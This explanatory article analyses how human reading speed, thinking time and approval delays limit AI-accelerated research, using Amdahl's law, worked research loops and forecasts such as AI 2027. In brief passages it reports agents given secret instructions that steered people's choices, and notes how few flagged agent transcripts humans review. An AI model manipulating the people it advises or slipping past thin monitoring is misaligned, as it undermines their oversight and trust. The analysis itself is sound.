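# Human thinking speed and decision delays as a limit on AI-accelerated research

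## What a research loop is and where people hold it up

AI companies now use their own AI systems to do much of the research that goes into the next ones. AI agents, which are language models that can use a computer, do most of this work. They write code, run programs, read the output and continue for hours without further instruction. They can work through the night, and a company can run many of them at once. The people who direct them read more slowly, attend meetings, sleep and take weekends off. When agents have to wait for these people, the delays may limit how fast AI research can progress, however many researchers a company hires.

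### One loop, hour by hour

A research loop is one cycle of choosing a question, building an experiment, running it, reading the result and deciding what to do next. At an AI company, the question is usually whether some change would make a model better. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists the work needed to get such a change into one of the company's main models. Researchers design the improvement, write evaluations (tests that score a model), build the infrastructure to try the idea at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and fold the winning ideas into a core training run. OpenAI writes that a failure at any of these points "can constrain the entire loop".

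In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher suspects that the company's training data holds too many near-copies of the same web pages, and that a model would reason better without them. Testing this on a full-size model would be expensive, so the researcher starts with small ones.

| When | What happens | Who does it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 10:00 | Hand the question over | Researcher | a moment |
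| 10:00 to 11:00 | Write and check the code that removes near-copies | Agent | 1 hour |
| 11:00 to 13:00 | Give permission to use a block of chips | Researcher, in meetings until 12:55 | 2 hours |
| 13:00 to 21:00 | Train two small models, with and without the near-copies | Chips, with the agent monitoring | 8 hours |
| 21:00 to 21:30 | Score both models and write a summary | Agent | 30 minutes |
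| 21:30 to Tuesday 10:00 | Read the summary and decide what to try next | Researcher, away until 9:30 | 12.5 hours |

The loop takes 24 hours. The agent's steps take an hour and a half, and the training run takes eight hours. For the remaining fourteen and a half hours, the work waits on the researcher, who thinks about it for 35 minutes of that time, five on the permission and thirty on the summary. A much faster agent would save at most an hour and a half. If the researcher responded immediately both times, the loop would take about ten hours.

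These numbers are made up, and the proportions depend heavily on the length of the run. One lost night adds little to a loop with three weeks of training, but it is nearly all of a loop with ten minutes of training.

*Wall-clock time* is time by the calendar and clock, as opposed to hours of work put in. The loop in the example took 24 hours of wall-clock time and little more than half an hour of the researcher's attention. A *serial step* must finish before the next can start, as training must finish before anyone can score the two models. The *critical path* is the chain of dependent steps that determines when the work finishes. In the example, it runs from the code through the permission, the training and the scoring to the decision. If the agent also tidies up some documentation on Monday afternoon, that job is off the critical path, and doing it faster won't make the decision come sooner.

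A *human turn* is a point in the loop where work stops until a person answers, judges or approves. The example has two, the permission at 11:00 and the decision after 21:30. Choosing the question does not add a third, because Tuesday's decision about this result also determines the next question.

### Which steps stop for a person

As of late 2026, agents write most of the code at the leading AI companies. The wider division of labour looks much like the one in the example. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 that agents write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI systems also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI describes its own staff in almost the same terms, and adds that people also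 decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

In the loop above, the agent does roughly the work of a research engineer, and people do that of a research scientist. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop of AI company staff, officials and academics, distinguishes these two jobs. Engineers write the code for an experiment, watch for crashes and fix bugs. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and divide computing power among competing ideas. AI was already most useful for the engineers' tasks, especially coding.

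Usage records from inside OpenAI show a similar tilt a year later. OpenAI sorted the output of its researchers' coding agents using the task list in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which divides the work of a frontier AI company into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyze and communicate. In January 2026 the largest category was code for research and infrastructure. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. The measure slightly understates planning because it counts tokens, the word fragments that a model produces, and a decision takes far fewer tokens than a program. Still, nothing in the data suggests that agents had taken over the "decide" part of the loop.

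Epoch AI also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far AI has automated it. At 4, the AI completes most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. The person more or less drops out only at 5. A task can therefore be almost wholly automated and still need a person to act, so a company that moves all its tasks from 3 to 4 may save a great deal of labour without removing any of the waits for people.

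In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. These figures count running time, so they don't show that an agent's day achieves as much as a person's. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions would not count as human turns, since a researcher can interrupt an agent that would otherwise have kept going.

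Agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, according to newer OpenAI figures that Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*. Results varied widely by task, with agents succeeding at 79% of checks on training runs but failing at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model). A researcher who gave agents a day's mix of work could leave them alone with some tasks until evening but would have to keep coming back to the others.

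### Too few people, or answers that come too late

People can hold research up in two ways, and discussions of the subject often confuse them. A company may have too few people to direct all the loops that its agents and chips could run, which limits how many loops run at once. Or it may have plenty of people who answer slowly, which limits how fast each loop runs.

*Throughput* is how many requests a person or team handles per hour. The researcher in the example spends half an hour on each summary, so their throughput is two per hour, regardless of how long the summaries have been waiting. *Turnaround time* is the time from an agent's request to the person's answer, and it consists of absence, queueing and thinking. Monday night's summary had a turnaround time of twelve and a half hours: twelve hours of absence, half an hour of thinking, and no queueing, because no other requests were ahead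 of it.

Suppose this researcher can look after eight such loops a day, and the company has agents and chips enough for eighty. Seventy-two loops never start. That is a shortage, and hiring nine more researchers cures it. But each of the eighty loops still takes about a day, because the ten researchers go home in the evening just as the one did. (They could cover for each other in shifts, if a colleague who took over at night knew enough about the experiment to judge it.)

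The two limits affect each other. When there are too few people, requests pile up, and the queue lengthens everyone's turnaround time. Adding staff shortens the queue but not the time one person takes to read a result and decide.

A slow loop matters more when each question arises from the answer to the one before. If the company wants to compare eighty independent ways of cleaning its data, it can try them all on Monday night and have its answer on Tuesday, without speeding up any loop. But with a chain of ten questions that each depend on the last answer, at one loop per working day, the tenth answer arrives after two weeks. It would arrive in a little over four days if people responded immediately whenever the loop needed them, including nights and weekends. A hundred researchers could run a hundred of these chains in parallel, but that wouldn't make any chain finish earlier.

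Something similar happened at OpenAI in August 2026, though the cause was a security rule rather than a slow reply. On 7 August the company restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allotted to experiments on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. Allotments to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up about 85% of the loss, so the restriction would barely show in a measure of total activity. But the extra computing power for other models was little help to anyone whose next step was an experiment on Astra.

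OpenAI's researchers also expect human limits to become a larger part of the problem. As automation proceeds, they write, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. They name computing power as another limit, which may matter more as other limits ease.

### Why the speed of a loop matters

Some forecasts have AI improving so fast that governments and AI companies could not keep up, which would require research loops that turn much faster than people work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the clearest version. A *software intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better algorithms, training methods and data, without any increase in computer hardware. More capable AI does better research, which yields more capable AI. Forethought's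 researchers estimate that software advances had been doubling the efficiency of language models about every six months with humans doing the research. They think the first systems able to automate all of that research might produce dramatically more advanced ones within months. They examine two major obstacles, the limited computing power for experiments and the time it takes to train each new model. They don't include human turnaround time because AI systems have replaced the human researchers in their scenario. That assumption is fair for the question they ask, but it leaves open how fast research goes while people are still in the loop. Six months contain about 130 working days, enough for 130 loops like the one above, run one after another. To fit those loops into two months, each would have to finish in about eleven hours, with work continuing around the clock. Training and agent work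 already take nine and a half of those hours, which leaves the researcher an hour and a half for both answers, at any time of day or night. Real progress comes from many chains of loops running at once, so this is only a rough guide to the size of the problem. Toner and colleagues similarly say that full automation could lead to compounding acceleration, provided that no persistent bottleneck emerges. The experts at their workshop did not agree on whether one would.

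## How fast people and AI agents work

The faster AI agents work, the more progress they lose while waiting for a person's answer. An agent that works at a person's pace loses one night of work if it waits overnight, but an agent fifty times as fast loses about a month of work at that pace. Psychologists have measured human reading speed well, but human thinking speed only roughly. AI speed is harder to pin down because people use the term for several different quantities, and because the large multiples in forecasts are assumptions.

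### Reading, thinking and office hours

The average adult reads English non-fiction silently at 238 words per minute. Brysbaert (2019) calculated this from 190 studies with 18,573 participants in *How many words do we read per minute?*, and put most adults between 175 and 300. People can't read much faster without skipping text, because the eyes take in seven or eight letters at each stop and make about four stops a second, or roughly 280 words a minute. Someone checking a technical summary probably reads more slowly than average. In an older test with college-level paragraphs, students read 212 words a minute while also marking a word that didn't fit.

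Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perform deliberate tasks at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They count how many different outcomes a person could have produced in a given time, ignoring variations that don't matter to the task, such as how hard a typist hits the keys. An expert typist copies two words, or ten characters, a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits per second.

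Finger speed doesn't seem to be what limits people. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Specifying one of the possible arrangements takes 65 bits, so the competitor took in about 12 bits per second while barely moving. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, that the typist's rate is like choosing one of about a thousand possible letter strings every second.

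The figure is rough. Zheng and Meister's own table runs from about 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects, with reading at 28 to 45. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that counting the unconscious signals people use to stand and walk would give a vastly higher rate, though he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight". Research decisions are conscious tasks, so this objection matters little here. A more relevant objection, raised by Jiang (2026) in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, is that all the measurements come from visible behaviour, so people might have a faster inner stream of plans that nobody has measured. Jiang doubts that a brain implant would release such a stream, because even if it shortened the path from intention to action, people might still form intentions slowly.

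The estimate also can't be used to calculate how long a decision takes. A yes-or-no approval carries at most one bit, which would take a tenth of a second at 10 bits per second, but the researcher in the example loop spent five minutes on one. The researcher spent nearly all of that time taking in the request and weighing it. The measurements don't cover weighing evidence when nobody knows the right answer, though they support the view that people can't greatly speed up their deliberate thinking. People also seem to handle only one such task at a time, which Meister described to Scientific American as a deep mystery.

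Working hours make a larger difference than any plausible gain in reading speed. An agent that runs all 168 hours of the week works 4.2 times as many hours as the person directing it, if that person works a 40-hour week.

### What "faster" can mean for an AI

A language model produces its output one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the closest counterpart to its speed of thought is the number of tokens per second in a single chain. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, measured 62 tokens per second for Anthropic's model in *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and 54 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its maximum reasoning setting. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so these models write 2,400 to 2,800 words a minute, which is ten to twelve times as fast as the average adult reads and a little over twenty times as fast as an expert types.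 Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price per token.

These ratios are far smaller than a comparison of hardware would suggest. Connections in the brain typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second, while the clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times a second. Some people conclude that AI thinks at least ten million times as fast. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay that uses chips from before 2025, explains why this doesn't follow. One tick of the clock does very little. Fetching a number from the chip's nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and even the smallest matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model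 needs about 200 of these in a row to produce one token, because each layer of the network needs the result of the layer before:

200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

This is close to what Artificial Analysis measured in 2026. The chip can process many other requests during the same 20 milliseconds, which raises its total output but doesn't produce the next token in any one chain sooner. The human brain as a whole also handles information much more slowly than its parts can. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensing cells of one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second, of which the person uses about ten.

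An engineer who works on chips for running AI models replied to the essay that purpose-built hardware could be about a million times as fast as the brain. This hardware would have a separate circuit for every connection in the network, and the engineer estimated that a model the size of GPT-3.5 would need about 310,000 times the silicon of a leading chip of the time. The engineer conceded that slower, shared hardware is much better value for money. The limit of about 50 tokens a second therefore comes from cost and design as well as physics, and it could rise.

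Generation speed alone doesn't determine how long a task takes, because models differ in how much they write. On Artificial Analysis's benchmark tasks (2026), Astra used 27,000 output tokens per task, while Fable 5.1 used 78,000 to reach the same score. At the speeds above, this takes Astra a little over 8 minutes and Fable 5.1 about 21, even though Fable 5.1 generates more tokens per second. In Artificial Analysis's *LLM Leaderboard* (2026), the ten highest-scoring entries with a recorded time took between 10 and 42 minutes per task.

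Converting minutes like these into a multiple of human speed requires timing people on the same work, and such comparisons are scarce for real research. One of the nearest comes from the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that its agents found a solution about 88 hours after the company launched the first of them. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on related problems for almost a year before their own breakthrough in August, according to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*. The ratio of calendar times is nearly 100 to 1, but it isn't a clean measurement of AI against people, because Buckmaster and Alpöge made heavy use of AI themselves and the results differ. OpenAI also started after hearing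 rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved, which is useful encouragement when choosing a problem.

The run also shows how much total output can differ from the speed of one agent. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem, or 410,000 tokens per second. There were on the order of 10,000 agents, so if all ran throughout, each averaged about 41 tokens per second, slightly less than the public models. Companies often report total output of this kind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) cites about 30,000 agents working at any one time at Anthropic in August 2026. At OpenAI, agents were putting in 5.7 workdays for every human workday by November. These figures measure how much work goes on at once, so they don't show how long one agent takes to answer.

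### The multiples in forecasts

Forecasts of AI-driven research usually assume agents that are much faster and much more numerous than people. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a model published by Forethought, Davidson and Houlden (2025) start from AI that could replace every researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking at 30 times human speed. They chose these numbers to make the scenario concrete. At a later stage, after about six more years' worth of progress at recent rates, the copies think at 120 times human speed.

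Even in their model, where the company has 900 times as much thinking to draw on, done 30 times as fast, their median guess is that software progress initially speeds up only eightfold, because the supply of chips for experiments stays fixed and each extra researcher working in parallel adds less. As in Forethought's earlier study, the scenario leaves out human delays, such as pauses to understand developments, check safety or assess legal risk.

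In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses a higher multiple. The scenario has 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best humans and 50 times as fast. In a footnote, Greenblatt attributes about a factor of 3 to working around the clock. The multiple also includes better coordination and the use of weaker, faster models for easy tasks. Per hour worked, the agents are about 17 times as fast as a person.

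The two forecasts therefore measure speed differently. If "thinking 30 times human speed" means 30 times a person at the desk, then Davidson and Houlden's agents are quicker than Greenblatt's while both are working. Add the same factor of 3 for nights and weekends, and 30 becomes 90 by the calendar. (A factor of 3 corresponds to a 56-hour human week. With a 40-hour week it would be 4.2.)

Current models already write a little over twenty times as fast as an expert types, so a multiple of 17 is plausible as a writing speed. But both forecasts assume that agents finish whole research tasks at these speeds, including the parts where a person would stop and think, and do them at least as well as human researchers.

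### What a late answer costs

Multiplying a delay by the assumed speed gives the amount of work an agent could have done while it waited. At 50 times human speed, an agent that waits 10 minutes for a reply could have done what a person does in 500 minutes, or just over eight hours. These are calendar hours, because Greenblatt's multiple already counts nights and weekends, so a person who works eight hours a day would spend a little under three of them working. If a request sent at 18:00 is answered at 10:00 the next morning, the agent waits 16 hours, in which it could have done what a person does in 800 hours, or about 33 calendar days.

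| Wait for a person | Lost at 50 times, in calendar time | The same loss in hours at the desk (17 times) | Lost at 30 times, in hours at the desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 8 hours 20 minutes | just under 3 | 5 |
| 1 hour | 2 days | 17 | 30 |
| 16 hours, overnight | 33 days | 267 | 480 |
| 64 hours, over a weekend | 133 days | 1,067 | 1,920 |

An agent working at 30 times human speed loses the equivalent of 48 forty-hour weeks of human work, close to a full working year, if it waits a weekend for a person's answer. Such figures are upper limits for a single chain of work. They assume that the agent can do nothing useful on that chain until the person answers, and that it would otherwise have worked at full speed the whole time. Often it couldn't have, because much of research consists of waiting for experiments. If the agent's next steps were eight-hour training runs, only two would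 fit overnight, however fast the agent thinks, so it would lose two training runs and a little analysis by waiting until morning. The larger figures are more accurate when the work is nearly all thinking and writing, as in mathematics or programming.

### Reading what the agents write

Fast agents also produce far more text than people can read. The 130 billion tokens of the Navier–Stokes run come to about 97.5 billion words, at three-quarters of a word per token. At 238 words per minute, one person would need 6.8 million hours to read them, or about 3,550 years at 40 hours a week, 48 weeks a year. Reading the text as fast as the agents wrote it would have taken about 78,000 people reading nonstop for 88 hours.

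Different assumptions change this result, but not enough to make the reading manageable for a research team. At 300 words a minute, the top of Brysbaert's normal range, it would take about 2,800 years. At the average speed, it would take about 2,400 years if the tokens averaged only half a word each, which is possible for text full of formulas and code. But people read formulas much more slowly than prose, so the true figure may well be above 3,550 years.

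People can check whether the proof is correct without reading all 130 billion tokens, most of which went into the search. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. Producing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours. A mathematician who trusts the checker mainly has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem. Understanding why the proof works takes longer, but a mathematician can start with the written proof rather than the agents' 2.7 million messages to one another.

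Most AI research has no equivalent of Lean. When an agent reports that removing near-copies from the training data improved a model, the researcher can rerun the test or look through the code, but no program can certify the conclusion. An average person reads about 7,000 words in half an hour, plenty for a summary and a few samples of the underlying work. That material is enough to choose the next experiment if the summary is honest and complete.

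People who check whether agents are misbehaving can't take that for granted, since the agent that wrote the summary may be the one at fault. They have to look at what the agents actually did. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and that people review about 50 of them. If each transcript took ten minutes, the company would need a little over 400 full-time readers to cover every flag, which a large company could hire. But only one or two in every thousand transcripts are flagged, and reading the rest at the same pace would take at least 200,000 people.

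## The argument that human delays cap the speed of research

Even when agents do most of the work in a research loop, making them fifty times as fast would speed up research by much less than fifty times, because the rest of the work would take as long as before. Computer engineers have used a simple calculation to measure this effect since the late 1960s, and it also shows how much human delays could slow research.

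### Amdahl's law

In the 1960s, some computer designers expected the next big advances to come from connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) argued that this would disappoint because some steps in a program have to run one after another. The "housekeeping" of managing data seemed to be work of this kind, and for about ten years it had made up 40% of the instructions computers ran. Amdahl thought a specialised machine might halve the housekeeping but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. Halving it would still leave 20 of every 100 original units of work to run in sequence, so the machine could be at most five times as fast. Cutting it to a third would raise that limit to about seven times. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

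The 1967 paper contains no equations, but the formula now known as Amdahl's law takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose a job takes one unit of time on one processor. Call the share of that time that processors could divide among themselves P, which leaves 1 − P for the serial steps. With N processors, the shared part takes P/N and the serial part takes as long as before:

new time = (1 − P) + P/N

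The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/N)

As N grows, P/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − P). If the serial steps take 20% of the time, no number of processors can make the job more than five times as fast.

Amdahl's law applies to any job in which only some parts get faster. Blekhman applies it to biomedical research in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If AI speeds up literature review and hypothesis generation 100 times, but those tasks take up only 5% of a project, the project becomes less than 5% shorter. The formula assumes a fixed split between the serial and parallel parts. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that this assumption no longer suits modern computers, and it may not suit research either.

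### A 120-hour loop

For a research loop, the sum has three parts:

total time = H + A/s + C

H is the time the loop spends waiting for people. A is the time the agents' share of the work would take at human pace, and s is how many times as fast the agents do it. C is the time experiments spend running on chips.

A research loop that lasts five calendar days, or 120 hours, might include 24 hours of waiting for people, 72 hours of work that agents can do, such as coding and analysis, and 24 hours of computation. If agents work 50 times as fast, the 72 hours shrink to 1.44 and the whole loop takes 49.44 hours, which makes it about 2.4 times as fast as before.

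| Change to the loop | Waiting for people | Agent work | Computation | Total hours | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 | 24 | 120 | 1 |
| Agents 10 times as fast | 24 | 7.2 | 24 | 55.2 | 2.2 |
| Agents 50 times as fast | 24 | 1.44 | 24 | 49.44 | 2.4 |
| Agents infinitely fast | 24 | 0 | 24 | 48 | 2.5 |
| Only the human wait cut to 2 hours | 2 | 72 | 24 | 98 | 1.2 |
| Agents 50 times as fast, human wait cut to 2 hours | 2 | 1.44 | 24 | 27.44 | 4.4 |

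Most of the time saved comes from the first tenfold speedup. Going from 10 times to 50 times saves less than six more hours, and going from 50 times to infinity saves less than an hour and a half. At infinite speed, only the steps that depend on people and chips take any time. Either one alone would limit the loop to five times its original speed, and together they limit it to 2.5 times.

Quicker human answers speed up the loop much more once the agents are fast. Waiting for people takes up only a fifth of the original loop, so cutting the wait to two hours makes that loop 1.2 times as fast. With fast agents, the wait takes up almost half the time, and the same cut makes the loop 1.8 times as fast.

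The calculation is correct for these numbers, but human delays cap the speed of research only if four things are true: some steps need a person, work stops until that person answers, the answer is hard to speed up, and each advance takes as many human answers as it did before AI agents arrived. There are serious objections to all four.

### Whether a step needs a person

Agents may learn to do the steps that people do now. OpenAI says it aims to build an automated AI researcher. The share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to company figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people did little of importance except set the direction.

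But people are still involved in the work that Claude leads, which corresponds to level 4 on Epoch AI's automation scale and so needs their approval. People also still make the major go/no-go decisions, and a company may want them to keep doing so even after agents can decide equally well. Liang (2026) argues in *The Novelty Bottleneck* that direction is also hard to hand over because people doing exploratory work often find out what they want only as the results come in, so they can't give all their instructions at the start.

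These replies show that people are still needed, but not that they always will be. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading AI companies expect agents to develop their successors without any human involvement by 2027 or 2028. If the companies are right, the limit is real but could disappear within a couple of years.

### Whether work stops during the wait

An agent waiting for an answer can often do something else. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) write in *Takeoff Forecast* that AI companies already keep their chips busy this way, running one team's experiments while another team writes code or studies its results. The forecast is a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during that year.

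This keeps the chips busy but doesn't finish the waiting team's project any sooner. To do that, the agent has to keep working on the same question by guessing what the person will decide. Suppose all 24 hours of waiting in the example come at the end of the loop, when a researcher chooses the next experiment. The agent guesses the choice, starts immediately and is right four times out of five. The next round of agent work and computation takes 25.44 hours, so the researcher's answer arrives shortly before it finishes. A correct guess removes the whole delay, but after a wrong one the agent has to start again when the answer comes. On average, a loop then takes about 30 hours instead of 49, and the overall speed-up rises from 2.4 to about 4.

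Guessing uses extra computing power. When one guess in five is wrong, the company runs about six experiments for every five it needs. Guessing also works only where the agent may go ahead without permission. An agent can guess which data a researcher will want to test next, but if a rule requires someone to approve a large training run, the agent still has to wait for that approval.

### Whether people can answer much sooner

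People can't read or think many times faster than they do now, but they may not need to. A researcher can judge a one-page summary much faster than the raw results of an experiment. Thinking also usually takes up little of a long wait. In the loop that tested near-copies of web pages, the work waited 14.5 hours for a researcher who thought about it for 35 minutes.

Preparation can remove much of the remaining delay. Blekhman describes Capable, a startup that announced a laboratory able to go from an AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. It got its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians and animal researchers on standby. Only one of the six parts of its system was AI for drug design. Some delays in biology are physical, such as breeding mice, and don't apply to AI companies, but getting approvals in advance would work for them too.

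However, a fast answer may be worth less. If a researcher saves time by relying on an AI agent's summary, the agent may be making part of the decision. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86% of the time. Some would presumably have chosen it anyway, so the agents probably influenced fewer choices than that. Liang argues that checking properly takes effort in proportion to the amount of output, unless a computer can do the checking, as with a program that has good tests or a formal proof.

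Even careful thought can be short compared with the rest of the loop. Suppose that two of the 24 hours of human waiting are spent thinking and the other 22 are absence and queueing. Removing those 22 hours would let infinitely fast agents speed up the loop 4.6 times, and removing the person completely would raise that only to 5 times. In this example, slow human thinking matters far less than the delay before anyone starts to think. Thinking time would matter more if good judgement required days of study.

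### Whether each advance needs as many answers

The four-part argument also depends on people having to answer as many questions per advance as before. Liang's model explains why that might be true. A project consists of many small decisions, and for some share of them the agent can't predict what the person wants. People have to specify those decisions, check the output, correct mistakes and divide the work into pieces. If the effort each of these tasks takes is proportional to the number of decisions, a project twice as large takes twice the human effort.

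Liang simulated projects of up to 5,000 decisions, 30% of them new to the agent. A more capable agent cut the human effort per decision from 0.84 to 0.36, where 1 is the effort of specifying one new decision, but total effort still grew in proportion to the number of decisions. The model assumes that each decision takes a roughly constant amount of effort, so this result isn't independent evidence. Liang acknowledges this and calls the result "essentially bookkeeping".

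Another of Liang's calculations suggests that the number of human turns could fall substantially. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a person wants every stretch of work between checks to have at least an 80% chance of being free of errors. The person then has to check every 22 steps, or about 45 times in a 1,000-step project. At 99.9% reliability, the person has to check only every 223 steps, or four or five times in the same project. Liang stresses that each extra "nine" of reliability takes about as much engineering as the one before. But each one also cuts the number of checks by about a factor of ten.

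Cheap agent work can replace human judgement too. A researcher who can run only one experiment may spend a day choosing it. If agents can prepare five cheaply, the researcher can run them all and see which works. There is no reason for people to spend the same share of their time on judgement once coding is cheap as they did when it was slow and expensive.

In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel explained that Amdahl's formula assumes a problem of fixed size. If people use extra processors for larger problems, the serial part can become negligible. Similarly, a researcher might use faster agents to learn more from each human decision instead of repeating the old loop faster.

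Kokotajlo and Lifland apply this idea to the choice of experiments. They imagine AI that chooses experiments far better than people do but doesn't speed up running them, which takes half of researchers' time. If each experiment taught researchers as much as three of the old ones, progress could be three times as fast even if every experiment took as long as before. A simple use of Amdahl's law would limit the gain to a factor of two, because it doesn't account for how much each loop achieves. If better choices halved the number of 120-hour loops that an advance requires, the speed-up of 2.4 from fast agents would become about 4.9.

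This is the best objection to the whole argument, but it has limits. Running five experiments instead of choosing one takes about five times the computing power. And if people still choose the experiments because agents choose badly, faster coding by agents won't improve the choices much.

### The dispute over AI 2027

A 2025 dispute on the forum LessWrong combined these arguments. In their supplement to AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long each stage of progress would take people working without AI help or more computing power, and then how much AI would speed it up. They put the speedup at 5 times once AI can code as well as the best human coders, and 25 times once it can do the job of the best AI researcher. It rises to 250 times for AI vastly better than any human researcher, and to 2,000 times for AI that far exceeds people at every mental task. At these speeds, more than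 a century of human work would take about a year.

*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* argues against such large speed-ups. Making a better model includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety, and some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. The paper gives the example of 200 activities that each take up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI greatly speeds up 190 of them but gives little help with the other 10, those 10 still take up at least 1% of the original time, so progress can be at most 100 times as fast. A 2,000-fold speed-up allows almost no exceptions, because if a researcher works 2,000 hours a year, a single one-hour task that AI couldn't speed up would cap the speed-up at that level.

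The defenders replied that AI at these stages would have no such weak spots. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research pointed out that AI 2027's "superhuman AI researcher" must outperform people at whatever would otherwise hold up the work. Another reply was that the scenario's AI researchers work 30 times as fast as people, so even if they were only as good as people at the ten difficult activities, the limit would rise from 100 to 3,000. A commenter asked readers to imagine a billion copies of each of the 1,000 best mathematicians, all running at 1,000 times normal speed. They could do every task that mathematicians do, so it is hard to see which one would hold them back. The defenders agreed that the computing power needed for experiments could seriously limit AI research, but this is a different problem from a task that AI can't do.

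The sceptic answered that speed doesn't make up for poor judgement. If agents are bad at choosing experiments, even a large number of very fast agents may still need people to choose for them. This is a good point about the years before AI matches the best researchers, but it doesn't apply after that.

In a follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, the sceptic accepted this and withdrew the objection for AI that has reached each stage. The original essay had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, but the scenario meant AI able to do everything researchers do to improve models. Given this broader meaning, the sceptic thought such AI might take longer to build. The sceptic still found the largest speed-ups hard to believe, but allowed that this "could be a failure of my intuition". The commenter who calculated the limit of 3,000 also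 thought AI 2027's speed-ups were too high.

If AI does every step, H in the loop formula is zero and human delays no longer matter, so Amdahl's law doesn't refute AI 2027. The law does matter before then, and Kokotajlo and Lifland reason similarly about their first stage. They suppose that AI makes coding about 100 times as fast, but expect research to go only about 5 times as fast, because people still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and plan what to do next. Most of that fivefold gain comes from using chips better, for example by putting more of them on the most important project, running smaller experiments and stopping failed ones early. They also warn that human thinking and planning could become a bottleneck sooner than they expect. The main open question is how long AI will be able to do most, but not all, of the research.

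An older claim from online discussions is that massive breakthroughs can't come every few hours while people are involved. People need time to have insights, and AI can't greatly speed that up unless it is good enough to work without them. If so, research would jump from taking months to running at computer speed. The limit on breakthroughs is plausible when each one depends on a person understanding the last. It is less convincing for a company with hundreds of independent projects, which could produce results every few hours even if each project took weeks. AI can also supply the insights itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours. The change is also less sudden than claimed, because companies are handing research over to AI one step at a time.

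### Why removing the last human step helps most

Handing a step over to agents speeds up the loop proportionally more when fewer human steps remain. Suppose the 24 hours of human waiting in the example consist of four six-hour turns, and the agents are already 50 times as fast as people. Each turn removed saves six hours, which is a larger share of the loop each time because the loop is getting shorter.

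| Human turns left | Hours per loop | Loops in four weeks | Gain from removing the latest turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 49.44 | 13.6 | – |
| 3 | 43.44 | 15.5 | 14% |
| 2 | 37.44 | 17.9 | 16% |
| 1 | 31.44 | 21.4 | 19% |
| 0 | 25.44 | 26.4 | 24% |

These gains are modest because the loop includes 24 hours of computation. In work that needs no long experiments, such as mathematics and some programming, removing the last turn would cut the loop from 7.44 hours to 1.44, making it about five times as fast.

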